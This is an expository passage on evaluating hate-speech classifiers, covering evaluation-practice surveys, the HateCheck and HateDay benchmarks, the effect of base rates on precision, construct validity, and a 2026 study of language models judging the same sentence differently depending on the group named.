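A paper can also state a criticism early without influencing the people who make it later. Dhar and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluation Revisited*, point out that specialists in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, had already debated at length many recent complaints about how language models are evaluated.

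### The same few scores

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on computer vision. Of these, 195 tested a machine learning model. Accuracy or error rate appeared in 76 papers, F1 or a similar measure of overlap in 74, and precision or a close relative in 48. In 175 papers, at least some test data came from the same distribution as the training data, while 53 used other test data. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and none analyzed fairness.

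These habits suit research on learning algorithms, much as Lawrence's test rig suits research on engines. They are less suitable for a company deciding whether to use a particular model. Hutchinson and colleagues traced the problem to six assumptions that lead from a model's usefulness to its accuracy. Two of them are easy to write down. Let *X* be a post, *Y* its correct label and *Ŷ* the label from the classifier. The usefulness of a decision could depend on all three, but evaluators usually drop the post:

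$$\text{Utility}(\hat{Y}, X, Y) \approx \text{Utility}(\hat{Y}, Y).$$

Evaluators calculate accuracy by giving every correct decision 1 and every wrong one 0, then taking the average. The score is therefore the same whether a car's software fails to notice a pedestrian on the sidewalk or one crossing the road.

The 2017 proposal rejects some of the six assumptions and keeps others:

| Assumption | What it leaves out | Does the 2017 proposal reject it? |
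|---|---|---|
| Only consequences matter | How the developer obtained the data and treated the people who labeled it | No |
| An input and one true label are enough context | Differences in interpretation, effects on the wider system | Partly, since it considers who is judging |
| The input stops mattering after classification | Which posts the errors affect | Yes |
| Numbers can express every effect | Harms that people cannot compare | No |
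| All errors are equal | Differences in severity | Yes |
| Test data resemble the data in actual use | Unusual samples, changes over time | No |

The most interesting disagreement is over numbers. Where the harms of false alarms and misses are not comparable, Hutchinson and colleagues would report them separately. They also think that a few comments from people affected by a model can add a great deal to what its scores show. A platform following this advice would not have to decide how many deleted posts describing abuse are as bad as one ignored threat. But it would still have to choose a threshold for flagging posts, and by Elkan's rule any threshold implies a ratio between the two harms, even if the platform never states it.

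Despite the overlap, Hutchinson and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper. They cite *Social Data*, the 2019 review by Olteanu and colleagues, but in a passage about internal and external validity.

### Tests for particular kinds of post

A developer can know that errors differ in severity without knowing which ones a classifier makes. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote the 29 tests in *HateCheck* to identify those errors. Each test covers one kind of content, such as direct threats or slurs. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that look similar, such as "I love immigrants" in place of "I hate immigrants."

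The researchers chose the tests by reviewing earlier studies and interviewing 21 employees of British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets themselves. Several complained that moderation systems remove posts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, so the researchers included a test for this. They wrote 3,901 sentences, most of them from templates with a gap for the name of a group, and five trained annotators checked each one. The researchers then removed sentences on which annotators disagreed too much, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

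They tried the tests on four systems. Two were versions of BERT, a language model from Google, trained on different collections of labeled tweets, one of them from Davidson and colleagues. The third was Perspective, as it stood in December 2020. The table gives the percentage of sentences that these three labeled correctly:

| Sentences | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective |
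|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | 87 | 76 | 100 |
| Neutral statements that name a group | 21 | 59 | 84 |
| Condemnations that quote hate speech | 27 | 33 | 16 |
| All templates, women as the group | 35 | 52 | 81 |
| All templates, disabled people as the group | 71 | 37 | 80 |

The two BERT models had almost the same macro-averaged F1, 0.71 and 0.70, on ordinary test sets drawn from the same collections as their training data. Yet one did much worse on sentences about women and the other on sentences about disabled people. The fourth system, a commercial product called SiftNinja, flagged so little that it missed 91 percent of the hateful sentences.

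HateCheck covers half of what the 2017 paper proposed. It sorts errors by their nature but doesn't weight them, and it deliberately leaves out user context. For example, the researchers dropped humor because whether a joke is hateful depends too much on who is judging. They did ask people about errors, as the 2017 paper recommends, but used the answers to decide what to test. They don't cite the 2017 paper. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019) is closer to the other half of the proposal, since it treats toxicity as subjective and examines whether crowdsourcing can provide good enough labels to evaluate it.

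Categories of error also vary by language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. A researcher who wanted people to weight errors by type would need a somewhat different list for each language.

The 2020 results are now out of date. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four current language models in September 2026. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, which is the average of the percentage of hateful sentences and the percentage of harmless sentences that a model labels correctly, expressed as a fraction of 1. By the same measure, Perspective would have scored 0.69 in 2020. One of the new models, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still flagged 27 of the 173 condemnations that quote hate speech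 (16 percent), but Perspective flagged 84 percent.

### Ordinary tweets

Röttger and colleagues warned that passing one of their tests shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. Passing doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a platform, where hate speech is rare. Tonneau and colleagues built HateDay by randomly sampling tweets from one day in September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and another 20,000 from each of four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labeled every tweet, and on average 0.7 percent were hateful.

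The researchers measured average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. Across models, it averaged 0.87 on HateCheck, 0.40 on existing academic datasets and 0.09 on HateDay. The best F1 on HateDay was 0.47, for tweets from India.

Much of this drop occurs because hate speech is rare. The classifier from the 1,000-post example caught 80 percent of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 20 of 900 harmless ones, or 2.2 percent. At the same rates, on 100,000 posts of which 700 are hateful, it would catch 560 hateful posts but also flag about 2,200 harmless ones, so its precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.20. To keep a precision of 0.80, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless post in 700. Rarity affects average precision in the same way. A random ranking would score about 0.69 on the English HateCheck, where most sentences are hateful, and 0.007 on a sample like HateDay. The three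 averages therefore can't show how much harder real tweets are to classify, although the low precision is still a problem for anyone using these detectors.

Detectors also confused hateful tweets with offensive ones, which were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each sample ranked as most likely to be hateful, an average of about a third were offensive.

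Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors available in August 2024, including two small language models with 8 billion parameters each. These detectors' scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026, but high precision is harder for any detector to reach when hate speech is rare.

The 2017 argument doesn't cover HateDay's finding about how much precision depends on the choice of posts. Olteanu, Talamadupula and Varshney held precision fixed to show what it leaves out. Their proposed metrics would be just as vulnerable to an unrepresentative sample. A survey might establish that deleting a post recounting abuse is five times as bad as deleting a sports insult, but the total harm also depends on how often the classifier makes each mistake, and an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong frequencies.

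### Measuring the right concept

Even with a representative sample and good weights, an evaluation has to identify errors by comparing the classifier's labels with human ones. If the human labels capture something other than hate speech, so will the result. Much of Olteanu's later joint work is about construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture.

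*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), which Olteanu co-wrote, borrowed a method from educational testing. Examiners can't observe a student's reading ability directly, so they infer it from answers, and they need reasons to think that the answers are good evidence of it. Evidence-centered benchmark design applies this reasoning to software in five steps. Benchmark designers define the ability they want to measure, create a pool of test items, decide how to instruct or adapt the models, select items from the pool and decide how to turn responses into scores. They must describe and justify each choice and provide evidence that it works.

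Liu and colleagues used a worksheet of 20 questions to examine three well-known benchmarks. One of them, HELM, measured social bias, among other things, with yes-or-no questions from real users, but didn't explain why those questions would reveal it. Designers often justified their metrics only by calling them standard or citing earlier work, and they rarely gathered evidence of validity. Liu and colleagues read only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so they may have missed evidence published elsewhere.

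Weighting a benchmark's scores can't correct for measuring the wrong thing. One benchmark for stereotyping includes the statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both parts are true, so a model that favors the statement hasn't necessarily shown any prejudice. If a survey found that people considered stereotyping ten times as bad as some other fault, multiplying the model's score by ten would only enlarge a number that measured something other than stereotyping.

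The 2017 proposal needs the same scrutiny. Its designers would need to show that people's answers measure how serious an error seems, not just whether people notice it, and to justify their choice of whom to ask. Lammerts and colleagues used a survey of users to decide how many posts moderators should review, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fully capture the burden on moderators of reading hate speech.

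Other papers by Olteanu and collaborators continue in this direction. Her profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists "Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge," which takes the position given in its title. Harvey and colleagues (2025) considered what practitioners need from instruments that measure representational harms, such as stereotyping.

The 2017 paper hints at this concern by asking whether precision reflects the quality that users perceive, which is a question about what precision measures. But its remedy was to change the weights, while *ECBD* starts with what the benchmark is for and what it should measure. Liu and colleagues cite Wagstaff on the gap between benchmark results and real effects, but they don't cite the 2017 paper, though Olteanu co-wrote both papers. The two papers show only a continuing interest in the problem.

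### The same sentence about seven groups

Wang and Song found a validity problem in language models that do very well on HateCheck. They used 421 of its templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, each with seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. A model that applies one definition of hate speech to everyone should classify all seven versions of a template the same way.

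The four models had a balanced accuracy of between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full HateCheck. Yet changing the group altered the verdict on 10.5 percent of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2 percent for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9 percent for MiniMax. To see which groups lost out, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each one:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \neq g} e_{th}\right).$$

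Here *T* is the set of templates, and *e* is 1 if the model is wrong about template *t* for a given group and 0 if it is right. The formula compares errors about group *g* with average errors about the other six groups on the same templates. For hateful sentences about women, Hy4's error rate was 8.3 percentage points above that average, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points above it. One of the BERT models in 2020 also did far worse on sentences about women, so this weakness has lasted longer than many others.

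Comparing identical sentences matters because raw error rates can mislead. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On the templates shared across groups, the gap was only 3.6 points. Most of GLM's false alarms about Black people were on sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

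The test also required an explanation for each verdict. Hy4's output described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its verdict, but they show that its stated standard changed. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the excess for women only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and with it Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about immigrants. Its explanations sometimes cited that omission.

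Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in meaning. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, while "that trans person" draws attention to the trait, so a threat against the second sounds more like an attack on a group. That difference can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening." The results come from short artificial sentences and four models from Chinese companies. The models may have seen the HateCheck sentences in training, since the test suite is public.

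Groups may differ in how bad they consider an error even if the classifier treats them all alike. Wang and Song found a separate problem in models that apply different standards to different groups, which would be a fault even if everyone considered all misses equally bad. Suppose two classifiers each miss 35 of the 2,275 hateful sentences that the templates produce. One misses five about each group, and the other misses 35 about women. Both have a recall of 0.985, and if the penalty for every miss is 1 point, both have a total penalty of 35. The second, though, catches only 89 percent of the hateful sentences about women and all of those about the other groups. A survey might show that women mind this more than other people do. But to discover that the classifier applies a different standard to women, a researcher has to compare how it labels the same sentence about different groups, which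 doesn't require a survey.
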